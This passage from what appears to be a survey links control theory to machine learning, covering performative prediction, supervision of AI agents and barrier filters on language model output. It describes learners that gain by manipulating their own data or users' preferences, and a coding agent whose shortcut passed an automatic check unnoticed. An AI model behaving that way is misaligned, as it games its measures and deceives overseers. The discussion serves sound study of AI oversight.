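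Engineers still use these remedies. *Finite-Time Markov-Parameter Identification of LTI Systems Using Non-Causal FIR Models* (2026) splits the input into an unknown feedback part and a known injected signal, then uses the injected signal to remove the bias that feedback causes. *Estimation of Heat Transfer Coefficient in Heat Exchangers from closed-loop data* (2025) gives an example in which the plant's parameters can be determined uniquely in open loop but not in closed loop. In closed loop, what engineers can learn from the data also depends on what they know about the controller and which inputs they can excite.

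### Alternating between identification and redesign

Once engineers could identify a plant under feedback, they could use data collected while one controller was running to design the next. Landau and colleagues write that closed-loop identification has become increasingly popular as a way to improve an existing controller.

Witrant, Landau and Vaillant (2023), in *Teaching data-driven control*, use the method in a student laboratory with electric throttle valves. Eight valves with the same part number behaved so differently that a controller tuned for one did not suit another. The students have no controller at first, so they identify a valve in open loop and design a controller from the resulting model. They then leave this controller fixed for a while, estimate a new model from the closed-loop data and redesign the controller. An adaptive controller in the strict sense updates both the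 model and the controller at every sampling instant, which is faster but makes the two updates harder to separate.

Each redesign changes the data for the next model, but the engineer is still estimating the same valve. Friction and wear may alter the valve over time, but it does not change in response to the model. People, however, may behave differently once someone acts on a prediction about them.

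### Predictions that change their targets

Suppose a bank predicts that a borrower is likely to default and therefore charges a high interest rate. The high rate makes default more likely. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, call such predictions *performative*. Machine learning usually assumes a fixed distribution of data, but they let the distribution $\mathcal{D}(\theta)$ depend on the parameters $\theta$ of the model in use. If $\ell(z;\theta)$ is the model's loss on a case $z$, its average loss after deployment is

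$$\text{PR}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{z \sim \mathcal{D}(\theta)}\left[\ell(z;\theta)\right].$$

Companies usually respond to changing data by retraining. They deploy a model, collect new data and fit the next model to them:

$$\theta_{t+1} = \arg\min_\theta\; \mathbb{E}_{z \sim \mathcal{D}(\theta_t)}\left[\ell(z;\theta)\right].$$

A model is *performatively stable* if retraining on the data it produces gives the same model. It is *performatively optimal* if no other model would have a lower loss after its own deployment.

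In the simplest example, the model predicts a single number $\theta$, and the outcome is then $1 + \varepsilon\theta$. With squared error, the best fit to the new data is their mean, so $\theta_{t+1} = 1 + \varepsilon\theta_t$. The table shows what happens if the first prediction is 0.

| Retraining round | $\varepsilon = 0.5$ | $\varepsilon = 1.2$ | $\varepsilon = -1.2$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
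| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 1.5 | 2.2 | −0.2 |
| 3 | 1.75 | 3.64 | 1.24 |
| 4 | 1.88 | 5.37 | −0.49 |
| 5 | 1.94 | 7.44 | 1.59 |

At $\varepsilon = 0.5$, retraining settles at 2, which is both stable and optimal because the prediction is then exactly right. At $\varepsilon = 1.2$, the predictions grow without limit. The last column describes a self-defeating prediction, such as a forecast of light traffic that attracts drivers to a road. In this case, the predictions swing back and forth by increasing amounts.

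The general theorem needs three quantities. The *sensitivity* $\varepsilon$ limits how far the distribution can move when the parameters change by one unit. The loss must curve upwards by at least $\gamma$ in every direction, and its gradient may change by at most $\beta$ when the data or the parameters change by one unit. Perdomo and colleagues prove that retraining converges to a single stable model if

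$$\varepsilon < \frac{\gamma}{\beta}.$$

For squared error in the example, $\gamma = \beta$, so the limit is 1. Beyond the limit, convergence is no longer guaranteed.

Retraining multiplies the distance from the stable point by $\varepsilon$ in every round, just as the cruise controller in the first section multiplied the car's deviation by $1 - bk$. Both loops settle only if the factor is between −1 and 1. A control engineer might try a smaller correction. If each round moves the model only halfway to the new fit, the factor becomes $(1+\varepsilon)/2$. At $\varepsilon = -1.2$ this is $-0.1$, and the swings die out quickly. At $\varepsilon = 1.2$ it is 1.1, so the predictions still diverge, but more slowly.

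Perdomo and colleagues tested retraining in a simulation based on credit records from 18,357 people. Applicants could alter three of their ten recorded features, such as the number of open credit lines, to look less risky. Retraining converged within a few rounds when the applicants responded weakly and diverged when they responded strongly. The applicants' responses followed a formula, so the simulation does not show how strongly real borrowers respond.

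### A stable model need not be the best one

A biased coin separates stability from optimality. Suppose a feature $X$ is either $+1$ or $-1$, the model predicts heads with probability $\tfrac12 + \theta X$, and the true probability is

$$\tfrac12 + \mu X + \varepsilon\theta X.$$

Perdomo and colleagues show that the stable model has $\theta = \mu/(1-\varepsilon)$ and the optimal model has $\theta = \mu/(1-2\varepsilon)$. For $\mu = 0.1$, $\varepsilon = 0.25$ and $X = +1$, the results are as follows.

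| Model | Predicted chance of heads | True chance of heads | Average squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable | 63.3% | 63.3% | 0.2322 |
| Optimal | 70% | 65% | 0.2300 |

The optimal model's predictions are exaggerated by five percentage points, but they make the coin more predictable, which lowers the average error. The survey *Performative Prediction: Past and Future* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023) distinguishes two ways to reduce the loss. *Learning* means fitting the present data better, and *steering* means moving the data to a distribution that is easier to predict. A company that judges a model only by its error after deployment will reward both learning and steering.

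The stable model gives its owner no reason to look for a better one, because new data keep confirming it. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare stable points to echo chambers and say that, in general, these data reveal nothing about how another model would perform once deployed.

This is the same problem as the hidden plant. In the first example, a stable model predicts 2 and the outcome is 2. That would happen if the outcome were $1 + 0.5\theta$, but also if it were always 2 whatever the model predicts. To tell these apart, someone has to deploy a different model, just as a control engineer has to change the controller. Some of the algorithms that Hardt and Mendler-Dünner review do this by making small changes to the current model and measuring how the loss responds, which in effect adds a probing signal.

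### From economic forecasts to machine learning

The idea is much older than machine learning. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner trace it to the economist Oskar Morgenstern, who argued in 1928 that a forecast published with enough authority would change the economy and so invalidate itself. In 1954 Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, and separately Herbert Simon, replied that a public forecast can be correct even when people react to it. Simon was writing about election forecasts that influence voters.

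They assume only that the outcome $R(\hat y)$ changes continuously with the forecast $\hat y$. Suppose both are shares of the vote between 0 and 1. A forecast of 0 cannot be too high and a forecast of 1 cannot be too low, so some forecast from 0 to 1 must equal its own outcome. This proves that such a forecast exists but doesn't show how to find it. Perdomo and colleagues added a condition under which ordinary retraining finds a stable model, even if the model cannot predict perfectly.

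"Performative Prediction" (2020) has 42 references, none of them to control theory or system identification. It presents its framework as a combination of statistics, game theory and causality, and mentions reinforcement learning as a more general setting. The framework is mostly parallel work, because its goal is different. Gustavsson and colleagues wanted to recover a fixed linear plant, while Perdomo and colleagues wanted a model that remains accurate after people respond to it. The theorem about the number of controllers also does not carry over directly, because it assumes linear dynamics, whereas the basic version of $\mathcal{D}(\theta)$ has no memory of earlier models. The rediscovered part is the difficulty of using data collected under only one model to learn how a system would respond to a different one.

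### When a learner gains by changing its inputs

Perdomo and colleagues study what happens when models change their data. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, study when a learning algorithm will change its data because doing so improves its score. They call a change that an algorithm causes in its own inputs *auto-induced distributional shift*. For example, a news recommender can predict clicks better by learning what its readers like, or by driving away the readers who are hard to predict.

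They say a learner has an *incentive* to do something if doing it can improve its performance. The incentive is *hidden* if the learner would not find it even with unlimited capacity and training. This usually happens because training rewards only immediate results, while a change in the data improves performance later. Changing the training procedure can *reveal* the incentive even if the reward stays the same.

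Their first test is a prediction task with two random targets, both with a mean of 0, so the best immediate prediction for each is 0. But if the learner predicts more than 0.5 for one target, the other has no variance at the next step. If that variance is normally 1 (an illustrative value), a prediction just above 0.5 adds about 0.25 to the expected squared error now and removes 1 at the next step.

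In the second test, a learner plays a prisoner's dilemma against its own previous move.

| Previous move | Reward for defecting now | Reward for cooperating now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected | −0.5 | −1 |
| Cooperated | 0.5 | 0 |

Defecting always earns 0.5 more reward now but reduces the reward at the next step by 1. The designers want the learner to ignore the future, so they set the discount factor to zero. A learner that works as intended always defects and so passes the test.

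The learners passed both tests under ordinary training, but often failed when Krueger and colleagues added *population-based training*, which trains many learners in parallel and regularly replaces the worst 20% with copies of the best. A learner that cooperated in the previous step scores better at selection, so the procedure copies it, even though the learner's own training doesn't account for the future. Failures were more common with larger populations and more frequent selection.

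Q-learning sometimes failed even without this outer selection. In three of five runs with a discount factor of zero, the learner kept cooperating 80–90% of the time. Krueger and colleagues attribute this to a correlation between its present and previous moves. Most of its data on defecting come from periods of repeated defection, when the reward is −0.5, and most of its data on cooperating come from periods of repeated cooperation, when the reward is 0, so cooperation looks better than it is for a single step. This resembles the closed-loop problem in which the controller makes the input depend on the state, so the data can no longer be used to tell their effects apart.

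Their remedy, *context swapping*, moves each learner to a different copy of the environment at every step, so the benefit of its previous move goes to another learner. This brought the unwanted behaviour close to its level under ordinary training in both tests, although with ten learners and selection at every step, up to 20% of moves were still cooperative.

Krueger and colleagues then simulated a news recommender. Showing users an article increased their interest in similar articles, and users came back more or less often depending on how much they liked what they saw. Over 20 trials, population-based training made the recommender more accurate, but users' interests also changed faster and further. The user base usually shrank to a single type of user within a few hundred steps. At the same level of accuracy, population-based training caused more change than ordinary training when accuracy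 was above 60%, and less when it was below. Context swapping did not work well in this simulation.

These experiments show that a training procedure can bring out behaviour its designers did not ask for. The simulation assumed that recommendations change people's interests, so the results do not establish how often this happens in real recommenders.

Identification theory has no term for this kind of incentive. Its estimators reduce the prediction error on whatever data the experiment produces, and the engineer decides how to excite the plant. Control theory does describe systems that act to reduce an error, but their designers want them to. Krueger and colleagues added a test for whether a system meant only to predict has started to act as a controller.

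The paper cites Åström's 1965 article on decisions with incomplete information, but not his work on identification. Its related-work discussion covers recommenders, incentives and learning algorithms that train other learning algorithms, but not closed-loop identification. That literature could have helped explain the Q-learning result, though it would not have supplied the idea of a hidden incentive.

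### Work that joins the fields

In *A Classification of Feedback Loops and Their Relation to Biases*, Pagan, Baumann and colleagues (2023) use dynamical systems theory to describe automated decisions about people. They draw the process as a chain of blocks, from choosing a person to making a decision, and distinguish five kinds of feedback loop according to which block the decision affects.

| Loop | What the decision changes | Example |
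|---|---|---|
| Sampling | Who uses or enters the system | Non-native speakers give up on a speech recogniser that misunderstands them |
| Individual | The person | News recommendations change a reader's political opinions |
| Feature | What the system measures about the person | A repaid loan raises a credit score |
| Outcome | The result the system predicts | A high interest rate makes default more likely |
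| Model | The model, through its training data | Police patrols lead to more recorded crime in the same districts |

The distinction matters because a loop can make a system look better while it serves people worse. Suppose a speech recogniser gets 5% of words wrong for native speakers and 20% for non-native speakers, who make up a fifth of its users. Its average error rate is 8%. If the non-native speakers all leave, the rate falls to 5%, although the recogniser has not improved for anyone. Pagan and colleagues also note that several loops can operate at once and that some of them reduce bias.

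Cai, Han and Cao (2024), in *Performative Control for Linear Dynamical Systems*, bring performative prediction back into control theory. In their model, the policy changes the plant's own dynamics as well as its state. For example, pedestrians may behave differently once self-driving cars are common. The state follows

$$x_{t+1} = (A + \Delta_t)\,x_t + B\,u_t + w_t,$$

where $w_t$ is a disturbance and the distribution of $\Delta_t$ depends on the policy. They look for a policy that remains the best choice for the dynamics it causes.

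For a plant that is stable under every possible change, such a policy exists if the total sensitivity of the dynamics to the policy is small enough. Unstable plants need a stricter condition. If deviations grow by 10% a step, a change in the first step is almost seven times as large 20 steps later, so the dynamics have to be least sensitive to the policy at the start. Cai and colleagues give an algorithm that finds the policy when their sufficient condition holds, and they test it on a simulated investment problem. Their theory is simpler than many real cases because the policy changes only $A$, and the effect of the input, $B$, stays fixed.

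### Accurate predictors and models trained on their own output

Recent theory makes accuracy weaker evidence that a predictor doesn't affect what it predicts. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (2025) shows how to find predictors that shape the data and still make predictions that no efficient test can distinguish from the true outcomes. It also discusses whether such predictors are valuable. The coin example gives a reason to doubt that they are, since a prediction of 63.3% can be exactly right even if it helped raise the chance of heads from 60%.

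Language models can enter a similar loop when text they wrote ends up in the training data of later models. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner describe the worry about *model collapse*, in which a model loses important parts of the original distribution. They also cite a proof by Bertrand and others that retraining on generated data converges if the share of such data is small enough.

A simple calculation shows why the share matters. Suppose a model has to estimate a mean $m$, and a fraction $\lambda$ of its training data comes from the previous model. Apart from sampling error,

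$$\theta_{t+1} = (1-\lambda)\,m + \lambda\,\theta_t.$$

This is the earlier retraining loop with $\lambda$ in place of $\varepsilon$. If half of the data is generated, an initial error of 8 falls to 1 after three rounds. If all of it is generated, the estimate has no tendency to return to $m$, and the sampling errors of successive rounds accumulate. Retraining a language model must preserve far more than a mean, so this calculation doesn't show what share of generated data is safe in practice.

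Human feedback creates another loop. Krueger and colleagues warn that a system trained on people's judgements could improve its score by making their preferences easier to satisfy. Adding new human data does not remove this incentive, because the system may have influenced the people who supply it.

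## Human supervision of automation and of AI agents

A shield or a barrier function can enforce only a rule that somebody has written down. When nobody can write the rule, designers usually rely on a person in charge of the machine to notice when something goes wrong. Engineers and psychologists have studied this arrangement for decades as *human supervisory control*. It is unrelated to Ramadge and Wonham's discrete-event supervisors, despite the similar name.

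### Five tasks and ten levels

Thomas Sheridan, an engineer at MIT, divided the human supervisor's job into five tasks. *The Work Behind Delegation* (Park, Arvi and colleagues, 2026) lists them as plan, teach, monitor, intervene and learn. An airline pilot, for example, plans a route and teaches it to the autopilot by entering headings and altitudes. The pilot then monitors the flight, intervenes by changing the instructions or taking the controls, and learns from the flight. The tasks form two feedback loops. In the faster loop, a pilot who intervenes because of a storm returns to teaching the autopilot within minutes, while in the slower loop, the pilot uses the lessons of one flight to change the plan for another.

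How much the supervisor has to do depends on how much the designer automates. In 1978 Sheridan and William Verplank, who were studying remotely operated undersea vehicles, proposed a ten-level scale of automation. This table paraphrases the version that Raja Parasuraman, Sheridan and Christopher Wickens published in 2000.

| Level | What the computer does |
|---|---|
| 1 | Nothing: the person decides and acts |
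| 2 | Offers a full set of options |
| 3 | Narrows the options to a few |
| 4 | Recommends one option |
| 5 | Carries out its recommendation if the person approves |
| 6 | Allows a limited time for a veto, then acts |
| 7 | Acts, then always informs the person |
| 8 | Acts, and informs the person only if asked |
| 9 | Acts, and informs the person only if its program calls for it |
| 10 | Decides and acts without regard to the person |

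The step from level 5 to level 6 matters most when the supervisor is distracted, because a level 5 machine waits for an answer while a level 6 machine goes ahead without one.

The 2000 paper also split the machine's work into four functions: gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. Each function has its own level of automation. An air traffic system might collect and analyse aircraft positions automatically but leave every instruction to the controller. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens advised designers to judge a proposed level first by its effects on the person, such as workload and loss of skill, and then by the machine's reliability and the consequences of its mistakes. They were wary of heavily automating risky decisions if a person would have to take over when the automation failed.

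### The ironies of automation

*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) is the classic statement of the worry that people supervise automation poorly. It starts from a designer who thinks human operators are unreliable and automates as much as possible. The operator is left with whatever the designer could not work out how to automate, which in practice means watching the automation and taking over when it fails. Bainbridge argued that people are bad at monitoring and that automation makes them worse at taking over.

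She cited laboratory research on vigilance showing that even a highly motivated person cannot keep an effective watch for more than about half an hour on a display where very little happens. An alarm can monitor the display instead, but then somebody has to notice when the alarm fails. Making operators keep a log does not solve the problem, because people can write down numbers without taking them in. Automation can also hide a fault by compensating for it. If a car's engine slowly loses power, cruise control opens the throttle further to hold the speed steady, so the driver may notice nothing until the throttle is fully open.

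Taking over from automation requires skill, which fades without practice. Experienced operators bring a plant smoothly to a new level with few actions, while inexperienced ones make it oscillate around the target. An expert who has only watched for years may have become inexperienced again, and will have to take over when the plant is behaving abnormally and controlling it takes more skill than usual. The expert will also lack an up-to-date picture of the plant's state. Operators who ran plants by hand sometimes arrived 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing.

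Bainbridge's most serious irony is that a company installs a computer to make decisions because it is faster than the operator and can weigh more factors, and then asks the operator to check those decisions. The operator is too slow to verify them in real time, a problem Wiener had also raised, and can judge only whether they seem acceptable. If human judgement was inadequate in the first place, Bainbridge wrote, the human monitor has "been given an impossible task".

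She suggested that operators control the plant by hand for a short period in every shift, or practise on a simulator. The computer should work by methods and at a speed that the operator can follow, even if this is less efficient. Failures that develop within seconds need a reliable automatic response, and if none is possible and the consequences of failure are unacceptable, nobody should build the plant. The most reliable systems may need the most spending on training, because their operators get so little practice.

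Some steps in this argument had better support than others. The vigilance limit came from experiments, while the worry that later generations of operators would lack their predecessors' manual skills was a forecast. The paper appeared in *Automatica*, a control engineering journal, so control engineers could easily find it.

### An experiment on complacency

A decade later, Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues (1992) tested how well people catch the failures of an automatic monitor. In *Adaptive Automation and Human Performance*, they gave 24 adults a simulated flight with three tasks. Participants had to follow a target with a joystick and keep two fuel tanks at the right level, while a computer handled the third task, watching four gauges. Sixteen gauge faults occurred in every ten-minute block. When the computer missed one, the person had ten seconds to notice it and press a key.

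For half of the participants, the computer caught the same number of faults in every block, either 14 of 16 or 9 of 16. For the other half, it alternated between these two rates from block to block. Everyone completed twelve blocks over four sessions.

The two groups did about equally well in the first block. After the fourth, the people whose computer varied in reliability were catching more than 80% of the faults it missed. Those whose computer had constant reliability caught far fewer, with no significant difference between those whose computer missed two faults per block and those whose computer missed seven. Constant reliability therefore seems to have made people complacent, whatever its level. When the computer stopped monitoring altogether in the last two blocks, the constant group improved but still did not catch up with the variable group.

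Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993), in *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, reported the same pattern in two experiments with 40 people in total. The difference emerged after about 20 minutes. When people only had to watch the gauges, they detected failures very efficiently, whether or not the automation's reliability varied. This complicates Bainbridge's account of bored operators with nothing to do, because these people missed failures when they were busy and the automation seemed predictable.

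The participants had only ten minutes of practice, and even the better computer missed one fault in eight. Parasuraman and colleagues suggested that complacency could also limit performance when automation is more than 99% reliable, but they did not test this.

A second experiment in the 1992 report found no lasting loss of performance when people handed a task to a computer for ten minutes and then took it back. This does not contradict Bainbridge, who was writing about skills that go unused for much longer. While the computer was doing the task, people noticed only a quarter to half of its small deviations, depending on the task.

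### Autonomy scales for AI agents

An *AI agent* is a program, built around a language model, that takes a goal, plans the steps and carries them out with tools such as a web browser. Researchers have begun to grade agents by autonomy, much as Sheridan and Verplank graded undersea vehicles. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) defines five levels, each named after the user's role.

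| Role of the user | Division of work | Control the user must have |
|---|---|---|
| Operator | The user plans, and the agent helps on request | Calls on the agent or approves its actions |
| Collaborator | Both plan and carry out tasks | Can take over the agent's work at any time |
| Consultant | The agent leads and asks for expertise and preferences | Can give detailed feedback |
| Approver | The agent asks only when blocked or before risky actions | Approves or rejects, and sets conditions for asking |
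| Observer | The agent does everything | Has an emergency off switch |

Feng and colleagues treat autonomy as a design choice separate from ability. In their example, a user asks a single agent for a report on the economic effects of generative AI. At the operator level, the agent suggests search terms while the user does the research. At the observer level, it delivers a finished report.

None of the 44 references in Feng and colleagues' paper is to Sheridan, Parasuraman or Bainbridge. The paper draws instead on definitions from robotics and on a 2024 scale for general AI. Feng and colleagues therefore rediscovered the idea of grading machines by how they share work with a person, but they grade the working relationship over a whole task, whereas Sheridan and Verplank graded a single decision. An operator-level agent may need approval for everything it proposes, and an approver-level agent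 may need it for just one login, but each of these approvals is level 5 on the older scale. The new scale also covers agents whose users are other agents.

The rediscovered version omits the four functions in the 2000 paper. An agent that can search freely but must ask before choosing or sending anything needs one level for gathering information and another for acting. Feng and colleagues also list as an open question how to keep approvers from "meaningless rubber stamping". The complacency experiments suggest that consistently reliable automation makes this problem worse, but they do not solve it.

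Feng and colleagues propose that an independent body should certify the highest level at which an agent may operate, and renew the certificate when the agent gets new tools. To find an agent's level, evaluators would first run it alone, then add human help until it passed a performance threshold. But this measures how much help the agent needs, which depends on its ability. An incompetent agent that acts without asking could receive a low autonomy level even though it is free to do damage.

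Sidney Dekker and David Woods objected in 2002 that the older scales treat automation as taking over a share of existing work, when it also creates new work for people. In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) object similarly that descriptions of the user's changing role leave out the mental effort each role requires. An approver has to follow the agent's plan, judge each step as an expert and anticipate side effects, often while using the agent for some other purpose.

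Liu, Saxena and Asthana (2026) reconnect the two literatures in *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)*. They trace the idea of levels from Sheridan and Verplank through the 2000 paper, and adopt Feng's five levels for rating risk. Their autonomy score is lowest when a person must be involved in every action. The score counts the person's presence as protection but doesn't account for how carefully anyone could check so many actions.

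*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) accepts that people cannot approve every action in long tasks. It recommends choosing intervention points by risk and reversibility, and relaxing approval requirements for agents that prove reliable. This saves supervisors' attention for the decisions that matter, but it also gives them less practice with the agents that seem most dependable. An agent's good record therefore does not justify reducing its supervisors' training.

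### Supervising coding agents

Researchers have observed programmers' supervision of agents more closely than any other group's. Park and colleagues watched 19 experienced developers work on their own projects with coding agents for about 40 minutes each. They then showed the developers Sheridan's five tasks and asked them to draw their own workflows. The researchers identified seven stages from the drawings.

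| Sheridan's task | What developers did |
|---|---|
| Plan | Wrote a plan that also served as the agent's first instructions |
| Teach | Sent corrections after seeing the result |
| Monitor | Watched the agent, or left it running and waited; reviewed the finished work as a separate stage |
| Intervene | Sent new instructions or fixed the code by hand |
| Learn | Updated files that guide the agent in later tasks |

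The clearest departure from Sheridan's loop is that developers wait while an agent works. Some used the time to direct other agents, and one said, "I just watch YouTube". The change in who learns may matter more in the long run. In Sheridan's loop, experience improves the supervisor's understanding, whereas these developers often stored the lesson in a file for the agent.

Park and colleagues acknowledge that showing participants the old framework first may have influenced their drawings. The researchers also applied the seven stages to 102 Reddit threads from the summer of 2026. Of 1,114 relevant excerpts, 366 were about reviewing and 73 about monitoring. The threads were chosen because they contained many such comments, so these counts reflect what developers discuss, which may differ from how they spend their time.

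Some of the developers' habits resemble Bainbridge's remedies. One developer periodically rewrote a risky piece of code without the agent, "just to keep the map in my head", much as Bainbridge suggested that operators take manual control for short periods.

*Measuring AI Agent Autonomy in Practice*, a study by Anthropic, which makes the coding agent Claude Code, measured supervision on a much larger scale by analysing millions of interactions. The longest runs, at the 99.9th percentile, grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes in three months. New users let the agent act without asking for approval in about 20% of sessions, and the share rose with experience. According to *Anthropic Measures AI Agent Autonomy in Real-World Use* (2026), a summary of the study, experienced users also monitored their agents actively, so fewer approvals do not necessarily mean less monitoring.

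Users at Anthropic intervened 5.4 times per session in August and 3.3 times in December, while the agent's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. In *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), reposted by The Greek Courier, Anthropic infers that models can handle more autonomy than people give them.

The success rate supports that reading, but the number of interventions alone does not. It depends on both how many errors the agent makes and how many the supervisor notices:

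$$\text{interventions} = \text{errors} \times \text{share noticed}.$$

Suppose the agent initially makes 6 errors per session and the supervisor catches 90% of them, which gives 5.4 interventions. A fall to 3.3 could mean that the agent now makes about 3.7 errors and the supervisor is as alert as before, or that the agent still makes 6 and the supervisor catches only 55%. This is the identification problem again, because the record contains only the product of two unknowns, the number of errors and the fraction caught.

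Control engineers would solve this problem by adding a known signal. Mitchell and colleagues propose something similar, in which an organisation plants known errors in an agent's output and counts how many the supervisor catches. Bainbridge had warned against artificially raising a computer's failure rate, because operators would stop trusting it. In the 1992 experiment, people also did no better with a computer that regularly missed seven faults than with one that missed two. Planted errors are therefore more promising as a test of attention than as a way to improve it.

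### Work that the supervisor cannot judge

An agent can reach a correct answer by an unreliable method. *The Oversight Fallacy* (Passi and Singh, 2026) describes an example from a biology laboratory that tests coding agents. The agent had to compare how fast fruit flies moved with a light on and off. The accepted method was to average each fly's speed and then average across flies, but the agent used one fly to represent the whole group. That fly happened to be close to the average, so the answer passed the automatic check. The scientists discovered the shortcut only when they examined how the agent had worked.

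Another risk in the same laboratory was that labels would be off by one video frame. The programming language Python counts from zero and MATLAB from one, so an agent that moves data between them can attach every label to the wrong frame. The graph would still look plausible. The lead researcher could quickly check for larger mistakes by seeing whether a walking fly's left and right legs moved alternately, as they should, but a one-frame shift could pass that check.

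Passi and Singh argue that supervisors need to know what the system can do, observe what it is doing, have control over it, and be able to intervene in time. In the products they examined, developers concentrated on intervention, with features such as pause buttons, and neglected knowledge and observation. More records do not necessarily help. When researchers asked a system of five agents one question about the birthplaces of American presidents, the agents exchanged 90 messages totalling 7,230 words, which would take about half an hour to read.

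These cases show how supervision can fail but not how often it does. The laboratory staff also had two advantages that many users lack: they knew the correct method, and they examined the work afterwards without time pressure. *Defining AI Agents* (Lassiter and Bent, 2026) cites a study by Shome and others in which some users misunderstood when they had to take over from an agent.

Experts can struggle to oversee AI even when the work is familiar. Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025), in *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, asked psychologists and computer scientists to check an AI system's grading of student answers. They had 20 minutes for 82 answers, or less than 15 seconds each. Participants often tried to check every test, but found this ineffective and frustrating. Bainbridge had described a similar result from 1980, in which a computer aid made performance worse because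 the operators still made the decisions themselves and then had to check the computer.

The problem of judging a better decision-maker was already known in 1983, but AI agents add two difficulties. Bainbridge's operators watched a computer follow rules that engineers had specified, so somebody could examine the rules in advance, whereas an agent chooses its method during the task. Her operators had also often run the plant by hand, but a person who uses an agent to write software may never have learned to program.

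Mitchell and colleagues build explicitly on Bainbridge and go further, claiming that "oversight degrades the overseer". They argue that extended use of AI weakens the critical thinking and specialist skill that supervision needs. They also describe a training loop that arises if a developer treats approvals as evidence of good work. A tired supervisor who approves fluent summaries then teaches the next model to produce more of them.

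They answer the objection that people will adapt to agents, as they did to search engines, by pointing out that a search engine returns pages to read while an agent acts. They also doubt that better explanations are enough, because people often do not read them closely and may accept wrong ones. Their evidence for lasting mental decline is weaker. It includes developers' own reports and an early study of brain activity in people writing essays with AI, but neither follows supervisors of agents over time. Their remedies would make sense even if no skill were lost. These include having supervisors write down their own view before seeing the agent's, limiting the length of shifts, and keeping those who profit from an approval away from the decision.

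### Many agents per person

The practice of one person supervising many machines also predates AI agents. A process operator may watch a large number of control loops, and Bainbridge wrote that such an operator needs alarms to find the right part of the plant quickly. A control loop usually holds a known quantity at a known value, so an alarm can sound when that quantity leaves its range. But each coding agent has its own open-ended task, and often no single number shows whether the task is going well.

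A simple calculation shows how review limits the number of agents. If an agent works for $W$ minutes and then waits while a person reviews the result for $R$ minutes, one person can keep up with at most

$$\frac{W+R}{R}$$

agents. With 30 minutes of work and 10 of review, that is four. If the supervisor needs another 5 minutes each time to recall what the agent was doing, it is three. And if the agents become twice as fast without producing work that is easier to check, the number falls to 2.5 even without the extra 5 minutes. Faster agents therefore put pressure on people to review less carefully.

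Developers in the Reddit threads responded by using more agents for supervision. Some had one agent review another's code and send it back until the reviewer found nothing wrong. Others used models from different companies, on the theory that they miss different errors, or ran separate reviews for security, missing tests and needless complexity. Many still checked the result themselves, because agents and people catch different kinds of error.

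Using automatic tests and a second agent to check an agent's code gives the person less to read, and the tests can catch some mistakes as soon as the agent makes them. It also raises again Bainbridge's question of who notices when the alarm system has stopped working. If the reviewing agent finds no faults, the code may be good, or the reviewer may have missed the same error as the agent that wrote the code.

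## Control theory for language models, and where it stops

A second agent that checks the first can substitute for an attentive supervisor, and so can a safety filter like those engineers build for cars and drones. To design such a filter, researchers have to treat the language model as a plant (the system being controlled), with a state, dynamics and a set of states it must not leave. Since 2024 they have tried this on text, on the model's internal activity and on conversations.

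### A barrier filter on words

A language model writes one *token* (a word or part of a word) at a time. It assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the program draws one at random. *CBF-LLM* (Miyaoka and Inoue, 2024) treats the text so far as the plant's state and each new token as a time step. Before each draw, it applies a control barrier function to the probabilities. In a car, the same kind of function limits how fast the car may approach a wall.

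Let $h(x)$ be a score that is positive when the text $x$ is acceptable, and let $x \oplus t$ be the text with token $t$ added. The filter allows $t$ only if

$$h(x \oplus t) \ge \gamma\, h(x),$$

where the designer chooses $\gamma$ between 0 and 1. It removes all other tokens and rescales the remaining probabilities. Suppose the score is 0.6, $\gamma$ is 0.5, and three tokens with probabilities of 50%, 30% and 20% would lead to scores of 0.2, 0.4 and 0.7. The filter rejects the first token, although the text would still be acceptable, because the score would fall below 0.3. The other two probabilities rise to 60% and 40%.

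Miyaoka and Inoue (2025), in *Control Barrier Function for Aligning Large Language Models*, tested the filter on Meta's open model Llama 3 8B. They aimed for cheerful text and took $h$ from a sentiment classifier. They chose 50 Reddit posts whose first five tokens sounded positive but led the unfiltered model to continue in a neutral or negative tone. The model then added up to 30 tokens to each opening, and another language model graded the results.

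| Setting | Tokens rejected per text | Naturalness | Positiveness | Seconds per token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 0 | 0.375 | 0.242 | 0.114 |
| $\gamma = 0$ | 368 | 0.358 | 0.368 | 0.141 |
| $\gamma = 0.4$ | 469 | 0.364 | 0.363 | 0.137 |
| $\gamma = 0.8$ | 575 | 0.327 | 0.385 | 0.140 |
| $\gamma = 1$ | about 10,500 | 0.324 | 0.660 | 0.548 |

With $\gamma = 0$ the filter blocks any token that would make the score negative. A setting of 0.4 did no better, so intervening early, the main advantage of a barrier function for a car, brought little benefit here. This is probably because text has no momentum. A car can be certain to hit a wall before it gets there, but a text filter can usually wait until the next token would make the score negative and reject it then. With $\gamma = 1$ the filter blocks any token that would lower the score, and one text ended in a string of hashtags such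 as "#lovely #fun #easter".

The classifier was also trained on complete texts, but the filter applied it to unfinished ones. A sentence such as "You are clumsy, but you have high aspirations!" sounds negative until its second half. Miyaoka and Inoue therefore also tried a version that checks three tokens at a time. All of its texts ended up positive, even when it chose between only two candidates at each step. A rival method that picked the best candidate failed on 30% of texts with two candidates and on none with five.

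### Corrections inside the model

A filter on tokens can get stuck if it has to reject all of them. *Stopping LLMs from Going Rogue* proves, in a continuous-time model of a language model, that if the controller can adjust just the first token, any function that meets mild assumptions is a control barrier function, so a permitted correction always exists. The survey *Deep learning from a control vantage point* (2026) describes a result of this kind for toxicity classifiers that holds for almost every choice of the model's weights, whereas a braking car has no such guarantee. But the theorem concerns the classifier's score, and the classifier may be wrong about what is toxic.

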